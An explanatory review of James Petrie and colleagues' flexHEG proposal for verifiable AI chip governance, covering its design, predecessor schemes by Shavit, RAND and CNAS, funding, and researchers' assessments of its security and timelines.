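# How compute-governance researchers received James Petrie's flexHEG proposal

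## What flexHEG proposes and the earlier work it builds on

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed security system for the specialized chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. It would seal an AI chip in a protective casing together with a second, smaller processor. That processor would monitor the AI chip's inputs and outputs, and could prove statements about the chip's use to outsiders without revealing the underlying work. It could also block some uses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents flexHEG as a way for rival states to make commitments about AI that the others can check.

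The proposal belongs to compute governance, the attempt to govern AI by tracking or controlling the chips and data centers it runs on. Compute governance focuses on chips because training a leading model takes very large numbers of them and only a few firms can make them. A hardware-enabled mechanism is any feature of a chip or server that verifies or enforces rules about its use. Some of these mechanisms are modest, such as the location-reporting chips described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which let an owner show that exported hardware has not ended up with a forbidden buyer. FlexHEG is much more ambitious, since its designers want one device that can support many rules, including rules nobody has written yet.

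### Why a state would want proof without disclosure

If two governments were each willing to limit the training of very powerful AI models on condition that the other did the same, each would need to know what the other's data centers were doing. Large data centers are hard to hide, but finding them doesn't show what they are being used for. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that beneficial and criminal training runs need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to examine that code and data, which are what a company or defense ministry most wants to keep secret. Disclosure could even speed up the AI race by giving technology to a competitor.

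A neutral inspector could look at everything and report only the verdict. Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers could find or create one they would all trust, and they offer the device as a substitute. Researchers in this field call the party making a claim about its computing the prover and the party checking it the verifier.

Zero-knowledge proofs might one day make verification possible without new hardware. They let a prover demonstrate that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. But IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* judges such methods still far too expensive for AI workloads, and warns that monitoring without a basis in secure hardware is cheap to undermine. The case for flexHEG also assumes limited trust between the relevant states. Petrie and his co-authors admit that these states may not need flexHEG if they trust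 each other enough to rely on inspections, informants and ordinary intelligence.

### The parts of the device

The second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions passing in both directions, along with some of the chip's internal state. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favor an arrangement they call an interlock, in which all traffic has to pass through a component that the guarantee processor can observe or control. The verifier then has less need to trust the AI chip's inner workings, which manufacturers keep secret. They prefer to put the interlock in the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of its cluster, because a different manufacturer can supply a replacement. That would allow the mechanism to be retrofitted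 to existing chips or servers. Building it into new chips would give better security but take longer.

The secure enclosure is a casing around both processors that detects tampering. It might contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical resistance changes when someone cuts or drills through it. When the enclosure detects tampering, it triggers the erasure of the device's secret keys. A stricter version also destroys the AI chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses.

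How strong the enclosure must be depends on whether the prover is making a claim about past use or a promise about future use. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure, which leaves signs of tampering that an inspector can find, sufficient for claims about past use, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. Promises about future use require a tamper-proof enclosure, because a government that had decided to break its promise could open a tamper-evident one openly and keep computing. A tamper-proof enclosure must defeat even a state-level attacker, or at least leave that attacker with a chip that no longer works.

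The guarantee processor communicates through attestation, meaning cryptographically signed statements by a device about its identity, software or activity. In flexHEG, these statements are receipts that record which data a chip processed and how. Processors on different devices can combine their receipts into broader claims that leave out the details. Receipts can also support the claim that a data center had no secret training run. If the receipts for all its declared work add up to its full capacity, no capacity was left for such a run.

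The "flexible" in the name refers to updates. A guarantee processor runs firmware, the low-level software built into a device, and will install a new version only if designated parties have cryptographically signed it. These parties could range from the chip's owner to a group of states. The firmware can require regular updates, say every three months, and stop the chip if none arrives.

Owners or governments could configure the device in two main ways. If it is used only for verification, it produces evidence but does not block anything, so other states have to notice a violation and respond to it. Alternatively, the guarantee processor can enforce a ruleset, an updateable set of rules, by blocking any computation that would break them. One possible rule is an operating license, a time-limited cryptographic permit that the chip needs to run some or all work. The owner controls what information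 reaches the device and could intercept a "stop" message, so the license is designed to expire unless renewed. Petrie and colleagues also sketch a middle course, in which owners lock their own chips into a ruleset for a fixed period and prove to others that they have done so.

Enforcement, unlike verification, can stop someone who does not fear punishment. It also gives whoever writes the rules an easy way to exert power over every chip. The device cannot detect a user's intentions in either configuration. A program that searches software for security holes looks the same on the chip whether its user means to repair or exploit them.

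### Adding up three receipts

Researchers usually measure the computing used in a training run by counting floating-point operations, or FLOP. Petrie and colleagues explain their receipts with an example in which three devices, A, B and C, contribute X, Y and Z FLOP to one result.

Say the agreed limit, L, is 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. (A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would get through about 2.6 × 10²¹ in a month, so three chips are enough here. Real leading models need many thousands.) The guarantee processors sign these receipts for a model K:

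- Device A contributed 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOP.
- Device B contributed 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.
- Device C contributed 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The processors check one another's signatures and add the figures, which gives 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is below the limit, so they sign a new receipt stating only that K was trained with less than 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The verifier sees that statement and a valid signature, but not the exact total or how the work was divided among the devices.

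Adding up operations is harder when chips exchange results, as they constantly do in training. Suppose A does 2.0 × 10²¹ operations and passes the result to B, which adds 1.5 × 10²¹ and sends it back marked "3.5 × 10²¹". If A adds that figure to its own 2.0 × 10²¹, it counts its own work twice, gets 5.5 × 10²¹ and reports a violation that never happened. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having every device keep a separate entry for each source and record the highest figure it has seen for that source. This log travels with the data. They estimate that it would take up about 30 megabytes for a cluster of a million chips, which is small compared with the gigabytes such chips routinely exchange.

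A developer could instead try to launder FLOP by training a model up to the limit, taking it out of the system, and feeding it back in as if it were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect incoming data, or that the device accept only data that has existed for some time. Such a delay would slow laundering but not prevent it. They calculate that with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a delay of three months, reaching 10²⁷ would require ten restarts and at least 30 months.

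FLOP counting is also the easy case, because "less than L" has an exact meaning, while nobody has defined a "safe" model as exactly. When a device cannot decide a question by itself, the prover would have to show the detailed receipts to a human or AI auditor under controlled conditions, and would lose some of the privacy that motivated the design.

### From Dalrymple's concept to the 2025 reports

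The original idea came from Dalrymple. He imagined chips, free of software bugs and immune to physical attack, that would apply a multilaterally agreed ruleset entirely by themselves. No authority would then need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The ruleset would also limit what future rulesets could contain, to protect owners from later abuse.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo that names no authors, gave two requirements that set the idea apart from other compute governance proposals. There must be no viable way to bypass the check and still use the chip, and decision-makers must be able to change the rules without new hardware. In a longer interim report that followed on August 23, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) described the same basic architecture but called the guarantee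 processor a "secure processor". They also reported work on a demonstration unit made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000. They did not intend this unit to meet the full security requirements.

The main reports are dated April 2025 and appeared on the preprint server arXiv that June. Part I, by Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, gives an overview and sets aside parts of the original vision as infeasible for early devices. Part II, by Petrie and Aarne, covers the technical options. Part III, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), covers treaties and other uses between states. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, commissioned the series. In the interim report, Ammann and Dalrymple had listed ARIA as their affiliation, and Aarne had listed the Institute for AI Policy and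 Strategy, a think tank.

Dalrymple's definition stayed stricter than the one in the reports. In *flexHEG*, a February talk, Dalrymple (2025) said that a device counts only if its owner can be sure no later update will turn it into a tool of covert surveillance. He also wanted authorities to be able to change policies perhaps every ten minutes, fast enough to respond to an emergency. The reports also count a device that only verifies claims as a flexHEG. An objection to automatic enforcement may therefore defeat Dalrymple's version without affecting the verification-only one.

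### Three predecessors

Much of the design has precedents. Three earlier proposals supply most of them, and all three came out before the flexHEG memo.

In a 2023 paper, Shavit described how a verifier could detect a large forbidden training run after the fact. At random moments, firmware on each chip would copy whatever model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) were in the chip's memory. The prover, the party being checked, would store this snapshot, and the chip would record a hash of it, a short fingerprint that would reveal whether the snapshot was later replaced. The prover would also have to keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.

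Inspectors then visit a random sample of chips, look for signs of tampering and collect the fingerprints. The prover has to produce a transcript that explains each fingerprint. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier picks a few segments to repeat and checks that each result is close to the next stored version. The verifier can't require an exact match because tiny hardware variations make even honest repetitions diverge. To keep the data confidential, the check runs on a "trusted cluster", a set of isolated computers that both sides accept.

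The number of inspections follows from a short calculation. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating snapshot. If inspectors examine s chips, they miss every such snapshot with probability (1 − q)ˢ. To catch the run with probability p they need

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

In the simple case where the run lasts as long as the monitoring period of T days,

q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT)).

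H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of FLOP one chip performs per day, C is the total number of chips, and f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day. The first factor is the share of all chips the run must occupy, and the second is the chance that an occupied chip has logged at least one snapshot.

Shavit applies this to a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP hidden among ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. Over 30 days, the run would occupy roughly 1,300 chips. With one snapshot every ten days, 95 percent of those chips would hold evidence, so about one chip in 8,200 worldwide would be incriminating. Inspectors would need to sample about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year, for a 90 percent chance of detecting the run. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic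 Energy Agency had in 2021. Larger runs are easier to detect because they leave evidence on more chips.

The arithmetic is more solid than the next step, proving that a transcript is genuine. Shavit leaves open how to do this, and researchers had already found ways to fool existing methods for a simpler version of the problem. Petrie and Aarne credit him for the least automated of their options, in which the device logs snapshots and auditors review them by hand.

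The second predecessor grew out of export controls. Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* as a working paper of the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, in January 2024. According to a copy of RAND's page in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper's subtitle refers to technical solutions for exempting items from two US control categories, which cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. The government could in principle permit a sale it would otherwise forbid if the chip limited what the buyer could do.

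RAND's "offline licensing" closely resembles the operating license in flexHEG. A permit can reach the chip by any channel, so the chip needs no internet connection. A "fixed set" is a group of chips that can work at full speed with one another but not with other chips, which keeps a buyer from combining many small purchases into one supercomputer. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that flexHEG draws on both ideas. Petrie had published his own firmware design for offline licensing in 2024, and he and Kulp later co-wrote *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

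Also in January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, jointly with Aarne's institute. Aarne also co-wrote the flexHEG series. Of the three predecessors, this report is the closest to flexHEG. It combines verification with operating licenses, and proposes a hardened "security module" on every high-performance data center chip that would block the chip if its firmware or license were out of date. *Secure, Governable Chips* argues that commercial chips already contain much of the necessary technology, though firms did not build it to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. It therefore recommends starting with firmware licenses on some exported chips and moving through tamper-evident to tamper-proof hardware, which it expected to take leading firms 18 months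 to four years.

| Proposal | What it verifies or enforces | Who must be trusted | Assumed attacker | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Past training runs above a chosen size | Inspectors, the makers of the logging firmware, the keepers of a chip directory and a shared trusted cluster | A company or state that cheats only if it can still appear compliant | Chips with secure firmware and logging, preferably in tamper-evident packaging |
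| Kulp and colleagues (RAND) | Possession of a valid license; the group of chips that may work together | The issuer of licenses | A buyer trying to escape export controls | Licensing and networking limits on exported chips |
| CNAS | Claims about workloads; valid firmware and licenses | The manufacturer or regulator that issues updates and licenses | Three levels, from minimally to covertly to openly adversarial | A security module on each chip, hardened in stages |
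| Petrie and colleagues | Claims about workloads; optionally, limits on future ones | Ideally no single party, given an open design, monitored production and several signing parties | States, including ones prepared to attack the device openly | A guarantee processor and a secure enclosure, built in or retrofitted |

FlexHEG differs from Shavit's scheme mainly in where the checking happens. Shavit's chips only collect evidence, which people check afterwards on separate machines. A flexHEG device would ideally do the check itself and release only the result. This protects secrets better but is less tolerant of tampering. Shavit's scheme can tolerate a chip that someone has broken into, as long as an inspector later finds the damage, whereas a flexHEG ruleset fails as soon as an attacker opens the enclosure and keeps the chip running.

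Even with an open design, Aarne and Petrie expect that states would eventually have to create an international body to oversee production and keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers. Their system would still depend on much of the supply-chain monitoring that Shavit asked for in 2023.

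## How researchers and funders responded

Most of the written response to flexHEG appears in long surveys of how states could verify an AI agreement. Several of these surveys cite the August 2024 interim report, so their assessments are based on an earlier description of the design. The surveys differ more on how much should depend on flexHEG, and on what governments should build in the meantime, than on whether it would be useful.

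### The case for starting early

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. It distinguishes verification tools that governments could set up quickly once they had the political will from those that would need years of earlier work. It places flexHEG in the second group, along with data centers that rival states both trust and chips that can run finished models but not train new ones.

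Supporters value flexHEG mainly because its rules can be changed after the hardware is in place, so engineers could begin before governments agree on the rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* makes a similar case for hardware mechanisms in general. It argues that researchers cannot predict which policies governments will want, and that hardware takes too long to change for them to wait to find out. It therefore recommends creating tools even though governments may later decide not to use them.

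Scher and Thiergart are most hopeful about a retrofitted flexHEG. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. The guarantee processor can be far slower and simpler than a leading AI chip, which makes it easier to produce and for rivals to check.

Their appendix entry is more cautious. They rate flexHEG's feasibility as "medium" and estimate a time of two to five years. "Medium" means some new technology is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably develop it in a year. All their estimates assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the US response to the September 11 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of the figures.

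Scher and Thiergart expect the guarantee processor and the enclosure to be the hardest parts, since every state involved must believe that nobody has hidden a backdoor in either. Like Dalrymple, they think a secure flexHEG could make it unnecessary to know where a chip is. But someone has to find an existing chip before retrofitting it with a sealed enclosure, and they consider owners' declarations, intelligence work and whistleblowers, the available means of finding chips, less reliable than controlling new chips during production.

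Scher and Thiergart also noticed that proposals for flexHEG and similar mechanisms mostly explain how a device could monitor or restrict a chip, with less detail on how it would recognize a forbidden workload that a state had disguised. Recognizing one is hard because training a model and running one both consist of basic arithmetic. The device could compare the chip's memory with the work its owner had declared, permit only approved operations, watch general signs such as power use, or leave the decision to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart do not choose among these. General signs look like the weakest basis, because they think a state might disguise training just by making it 20 percent slower, a delay it could tolerate.

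For simplicity, they use "FlexHEG" as a label for several on-chip mechanisms, including those in the RAND and CNAS reports of January 2024, so some of their praise also applies to mechanisms other than flexHEG.

If states needed verification soon, Scher and Thiergart would turn to a simpler method that applies RAND's fixed-set idea through a data center's wiring. Chips would be grouped in pods of, say, 128, with only very slow connections between pods. A pod could still answer users' questions with a finished model, because only text has to pass in and out, but it could not easily join a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange much bigger updates. Cameras and inspections could confirm the wiring without access to code. If the prover allowed access to code, inspectors could read it and would need much less new technology.

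### A $4.1 million research round

Private donors also backed early work on flexHEG. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists about $4.1 million in recommended grants, all for projects that aimed to show that flexHEG is feasible or to develop the technology further. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn accounted for $2.7 million. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, accounted for $1 million, and the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson for $0.4 million. The organizers had expected a total between $1 million and $4 million.

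| Recipient | Recommended amount | Main funder |
|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 | Tallinn |
| Earendil (Security Layers Project) | $778,000 | Tallinn |
| Earendil (Standards Infrastructure Project) | $564,000 | Tallinn |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| TamperSec | $461,000 | Tallinn |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 | Future of Life Institute |
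| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Mila, a Quebec AI institute | $29,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 | Future of Life Institute |

Three companies, Amodo Design, Earendil and TamperSec, account for about three-quarters of the money. Tallinn's contribution was entirely for these companies, and the Future of Life Institute's was entirely for universities and nonprofits. The list gives the purpose of most grants only as "general support", but Scher and Thiergart cite TamperSec in connection with tamper-evident and tamper-proof chips. The fund warns that some grants might not go ahead.

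Four recommenders in the funding round estimated how useful extra money would be to each applicant, and the funders decided how much weight to give each recommender. The fund designed this process to favor projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that all of them find acceptable, so the grants don't show that the whole field had confidence in flexHEG. None of the four recommenders publicly objected to any grant. But the round was meant to find out whether flexHEG can work, and a donor could support that while doubting that it will.

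### Narrower devices and a shared data center

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, appeared in July 2025. Its 27 authors, led by researchers at Oxford, looked for a scheme that would not depend on speculative advances in technology. They concluded that states could verify compliance with rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One way would be to install narrow-purpose devices in the data centers and set up a separate facility that both sides trust.

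The devices would sit in the network of the prover's data center and publish a hash, or fingerprint, of the traffic between important points. The prover keeps the data and later brings it to a neutral data center, perhaps in a third country, where both sides have inspected the hardware and control who and what enters. Computers there recalculate the hashes to confirm that the data is genuine. They then run the verifier's tests, release only the results and delete the data.

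In another version, the AI chips produce the hashes themselves using confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that hides data even from the machine's operator.

Unlike a flexHEG device, the network device in the Oxford scheme only records, so it can be simple enough for rivals to inspect thoroughly or to manufacture together in an older factory. The scheme is adaptable because the parties can change the tests in the neutral data center without replacing the recording devices. But they must agree on where to put that center, and the prover has to send its most sensitive data there. Harack and colleagues expect that each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the center's computers. They also admit that the network version leaves open many questions about difficulty, cost and time.

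One group of researchers is interested in flexHEG but cautious about it. They describe it as a "more speculative" alternative to confidential computing for ensuring that certain data, such as model weights, leaves the hardware only in encrypted form. They are also cautious about enclosures strong enough to need no outside monitoring. In their own plan, inspectors check the hardware, and cameras and other sensors then monitor it continuously. They credit the flexHEG interim report as an inspiration but note that its methods "differ substantially" from theirs.

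Harack and colleagues' sharpest criticism concerns new mechanisms built into AI chips, which they think rivals would find very hard to trust. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. No known method can image all of them without destroying the chip, or prove that two chips are identical. This criticism applies to a flexHEG whose guarantee processor is part of the AI chip itself, but not to the retrofitted design, which encloses the AI chip in hardware that both sides have checked. They cite the retrofitted design as a way to govern an AI chip that nobody trusts.

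Harack and colleagues also consider enclosures of different sizes. They accept flexHEG's approach of enclosing individual chips as one valid option, but a pod of dozens to hundreds may be more useful because large models need many chips working together. Chips often fail, though, and an inspector might have to be present whenever a technician opened a pod to replace one. For armed forces that want to hide their hardware, Harack and colleagues suggest a shipping container of inspected chips, which the owner could move anywhere while sensors inside reported any tampering. They call this idea, which resembles flexHEG on a larger scale, highly speculative.

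Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, avoid relying on any single device. Their RAND working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside AI chips
- network taps, which intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programs
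- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

A full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so a state trying to cheat would have to get past all of them. Baker and colleagues expect the three layers that depend on people to be available soonest. They think states could probably circumvent the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Baker and colleagues name flexHEG as their example of a network tap. Engineers could add taps to existing chips and design them primarily for security, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Baker and colleagues also list an unsolved problem much like the one Scher and Thiergart noticed, which is how to show from the intercepted data that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared.

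Classifying flexHEG as a tap leaves out its ability to block computations. Baker and colleagues do discuss mechanisms that enforce rules as well as verify them. They suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, but this advice is not specific to flexHEG.

### Simpler measures in the meantime

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues are more interested in enforcement. Most of them are independent researchers, and one belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. Their paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system that would stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computing. FlexHEG's FLOP counting is one of the methods they consider.

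Some compute-governance researchers rate flexHEG as highly resistant to tampering, but also as difficult to build and not yet available. They therefore want governments to pursue two simpler measures in parallel, both of which flexHEG could later make more secure. One is an operating license that a chip has to renew after a certain amount of computation. Manufacturers could add this to existing chips through firmware updates. The other is RAND's "fixed set" proposal, which would limit cluster size.

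Neither licensing nor fixed sets are very robust. A well-funded attacker might tamper with the firmware or forge a license, and fixed sets become less useful as developers learn to train models on scattered groups of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research that achieved similar results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. Training on scattered chips also weakens the pod arrangement that Scher and Thiergart suggested for an emergency, although they warned of this trend themselves. If these simple measures are becoming less effective, governments have more reason to develop something like flexHEG, which could count the computation directly.

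Petrie and colleagues expected many readers to find flexHEG "excessive or overly ambitious", and answered them in their main report. They intend it for the risks of more advanced future AI, and think development may need to begin soon because it will take a long time. They also argue that an unfinished flexHEG would be useful. A handful of prototypes could let states run tests on AI models and prove the results to one another. A version that rivals did not fully trust could still add to other evidence about a country's behavior.

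Petrie and Aarne also see uses for systems that meet only some of their goals. Their position is therefore close to that of researchers who want several imperfect checks at once. But a partial version might not support flexHEG's most ambitious use, which is making binding promises about future computing.

### Overlap between authors and respondents

Many of these people have worked together. Petrie and Kulp both co-wrote *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which grew out of an August 2024 workshop and refers readers to the flexHEG interim report for other options. Kulp also co-wrote the RAND working paper with Baker. Aarne, who co-wrote all three flexHEG reports, is listed sixth on the Oxford report and Scher seventh, in an order based roughly on contribution. Scher and Thiergart thank Petrie, Kulp, Harack and Baker for discussion or feedback, and note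 that those they thank do not necessarily agree with them.

Several favorable reports from overlapping groups are weaker evidence than the same number from people with no connection to the project. People who work on the same narrow subject tend to read and advise one another, and this overlap doesn't make their judgments wrong. It also didn't produce uniform praise. The Oxford report calls flexHEG speculative even though Aarne is one of its authors, although it also states that its authors may not agree with every claim.

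Later publications also reuse ideas and estimates from earlier ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues did not help write the flexHEG reports, but they took most of their mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart. They cite the interim report by Petrie and his co-authors for their estimate that flexHEG needs several years of research, so it is not an independent estimate.

Tests by outsiders would provide more independent evidence. Baker and colleagues recommend that companies and intelligence agencies try to break the proposed systems, and suggest a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

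## Whether it can resist a state and be ready in time

The hardest attacker for flexHEG to resist would be a government that owns the chips. It would have the devices in its own buildings for years, could take some apart for practice, and would not have to fear the police. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the open challenges for hardware mechanisms in general.

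Dalrymple also treats physical security as the least certain part of flexHEG. He argues that a US defense research project in the 2010s showed how to write software with no exploitable bugs, but he considers protection against physical attack "less clearly possible". He is still optimistic because he thinks any device has a limited surface, so designers should be able to list every way information could get out and block each one. He divides the work into six parts and acknowledges that engineers have not completely solved all of them. His argument gives reason to think that no law of physics rules out such protection, but it doesn't include a cost estimate or a way to know that the list is complete.

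### What a state could bring to an attack

Petrie and Aarne expect an attacker to have more resources the more openly it can act. A company evading its own country's rules would have to limit the secret to a few trusted employees, because any of them might report it. The group may be larger in practice, since dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud. A state secretly breaking a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists. It might also have helped design or manufacture the device, which would have let it build in a weakness that others would struggle to find. A state that had openly abandoned the treaty could use thousands of experts and would not have to hide the damage.

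Breaking into one device could be enough to steal a valuable model, but a state that wanted to escape a limit on training might need thousands or even millions of working chips. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, though they find it difficult to estimate the cost of each additional device. Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, is more confident. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), he calls it economically implausible for even a very capable state to alter thousands of chips one at a time. Neither paper gives the cost per chip, on which the disagreement depends.

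Ansari is more worried about a hidden weakness that enters during design or manufacture and affects a whole production run. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), Ilhan, Withers and colleagues studied this problem for chips in general. They found that no single existing technique gives enough protection, and they recommend several layers of defense. Withers also co-wrote the CNAS report, and Harack, another co-author of the 2026 paper, led the Oxford report.

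Some devices already have strong enclosures. According to Petrie and Aarne, four devices on sale in April 2025 had the top rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Manufacturers reveal little about how these enclosures work, probably because secrecy helps protect them. FlexHEG would have to work without that secrecy, since rival states would insist on examining the design.

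AI chips are also hard to seal. Some give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the casing. They also break down often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware faults caused most of the unplanned interruptions. A technician who opens a sealed casing to replace a part looks much like an attacker. Among other things, Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips in each casing so that it can keep working after a few failures.

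### Why inspection asks less of the hardware

A tamper-evident enclosure forces a cheating state to hide the damage on every chip it alters. Petrie and Aarne think such an enclosure could probably work without a battery or a self-destruct mechanism. Engineers could adapt the seals and cameras that inspectors already use to monitor nuclear material. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that a state could defeat seals across a large share of a data center undetected.

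Random sampling, which Shavit also relied on, can make up for imperfect seals. Suppose a state has altered 1 percent of the chips in a very large data center, and inspectors examine 300 chips at random. If they recognize every altered chip they see, the chance that they miss the cheating is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If they recognize only half of the altered chips, the chance rises to 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22 percent. Doubling the sample to 600 brings it back to about 5 percent. But no number of inspections would catch a state that could open and close every seal without a trace.

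Preventing tampering leaves much less room for error. A tamper-proof device has to detect an attack and disable itself before the attacker gains control, possibly years after it left the factory and with no outside power. It also has to work against methods its designers never thought of. If it disables itself permanently, a false alarm could destroy an expensive chip whose owner had done nothing wrong.

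Petrie and Aarne think the device can be imperfect as long as cheating isn't worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. They compare this with the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say makes secret violations riskier through surprise inspections. The convention is a poor precedent because it has no standing inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program after joining it. Ansari uses a better precedent, the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of nuclear material, and recommends following it by making the hardware tamper-evident rather than trying to make it completely tamper-proof.

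### The April 2026 taxonomy

Ansari reviewed the literature on 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI and rated how close each was to use. The ratings follow technology readiness levels, an engineering scale from 1 (a bare concept) to 9 (a system proven in practice). Some mechanisms have two ratings because a simple version is much closer to use than a secure one.

| Rating | Readiness level | Meaning | Mechanisms relevant to flexHEG |
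|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection of data centers |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no basic research | Software-based location checks; attestation using existing commercial features |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but without a working prototype | FlexHEG's verifiable claims; FLOP counting on the chip; hardware off-switches; attestation that resists a state |
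| Speculative | 1 | A concept with no clear way to build it | Requiring several parties to sign before a training run can start |

Ansari's main finding is that treaties need some mechanisms that don't exist yet. A government regulating its own companies can start with the records that cloud providers already keep. A treaty among many states would depend much more on mechanisms in the "requires R&D" group, including flexHEG. But Ansari also counts physical inspection among the core tools for such a treaty, and that could begin now. The gap is therefore mainly in proving what chips have computed, since states already have other ways to check where large data centers are and who owns them.

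Ansari favors flexHEG's single enclosure for international verification because designers can concentrate their defenses in one place. The drawback is that everything then depends on one guarantee processor. Ansari also states that published work had not addressed how much the device would slow a chip by handling all its traffic, but Petrie and Aarne had estimated part of this. Encrypting a chip's traffic to the wider network would take computing equal to about 0.5 percent of an Nvidia H100's capacity, and encrypting the faster links between neighboring chips about 3 percent. These are rough calculations for encryption alone, not measurements of a working device.

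The ratings come from one author's reading of published work, and Ansari notes that secret research may be further ahead. For flexHEG, Ansari relies heavily on the overview by Petrie and colleagues, so the low rating is weak evidence that an independent expert would find the design as hard to build as Petrie's team does.

### Development time and deployment time

Published estimates range from about one year to twelve, partly because they measure different things. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, the August 2024 memo, aimed only for "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025, and only with a coordinated research effort. Much work would remain to turn a prototype into a product and get it into most data centers.

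Petrie and Aarne come closest to separating the time needed to add flexHEG to new chips from the time needed for those chips to replace older ones. If flexHEG were built into new chips, they think manufacturers might take one to four years to add it to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for training leading models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on how quickly new generations of Nvidia chips have displaced old ones. The total would be 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer begins serious work. A retrofit or firmware update could be in use within two to four years, but only if it fits easily into existing systems.

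The longest estimate comes from *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting essay from early 2026 about hardware-enabled mechanisms in general. It treats flexHEG as a particularly promising example.

| Estimate | Development | Deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 memo | Prototypes by the end of 2025 | No estimate | No estimate |
| CNAS, on-chip security | 18 months to 4 years, by leading chip firms | 4 more years, as Ansari reports it | 5.5 to 8 years |
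| Petrie and Aarne, tamper-evident enclosure only | Usable results in 1 to 3 years | No separate estimate | No estimate |
| Petrie and Aarne, retrofit or firmware | Included in the total | Included in the total | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
| Petrie and Aarne, built into new chips | 1 to 4 years | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, tamper-evident retrofit | 1 to 4 years | 2 to 4 years | 3 to 8 years |
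| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, tamper-proof | 3 to 7 years | 3 to 5 years | 6 to 12 years |

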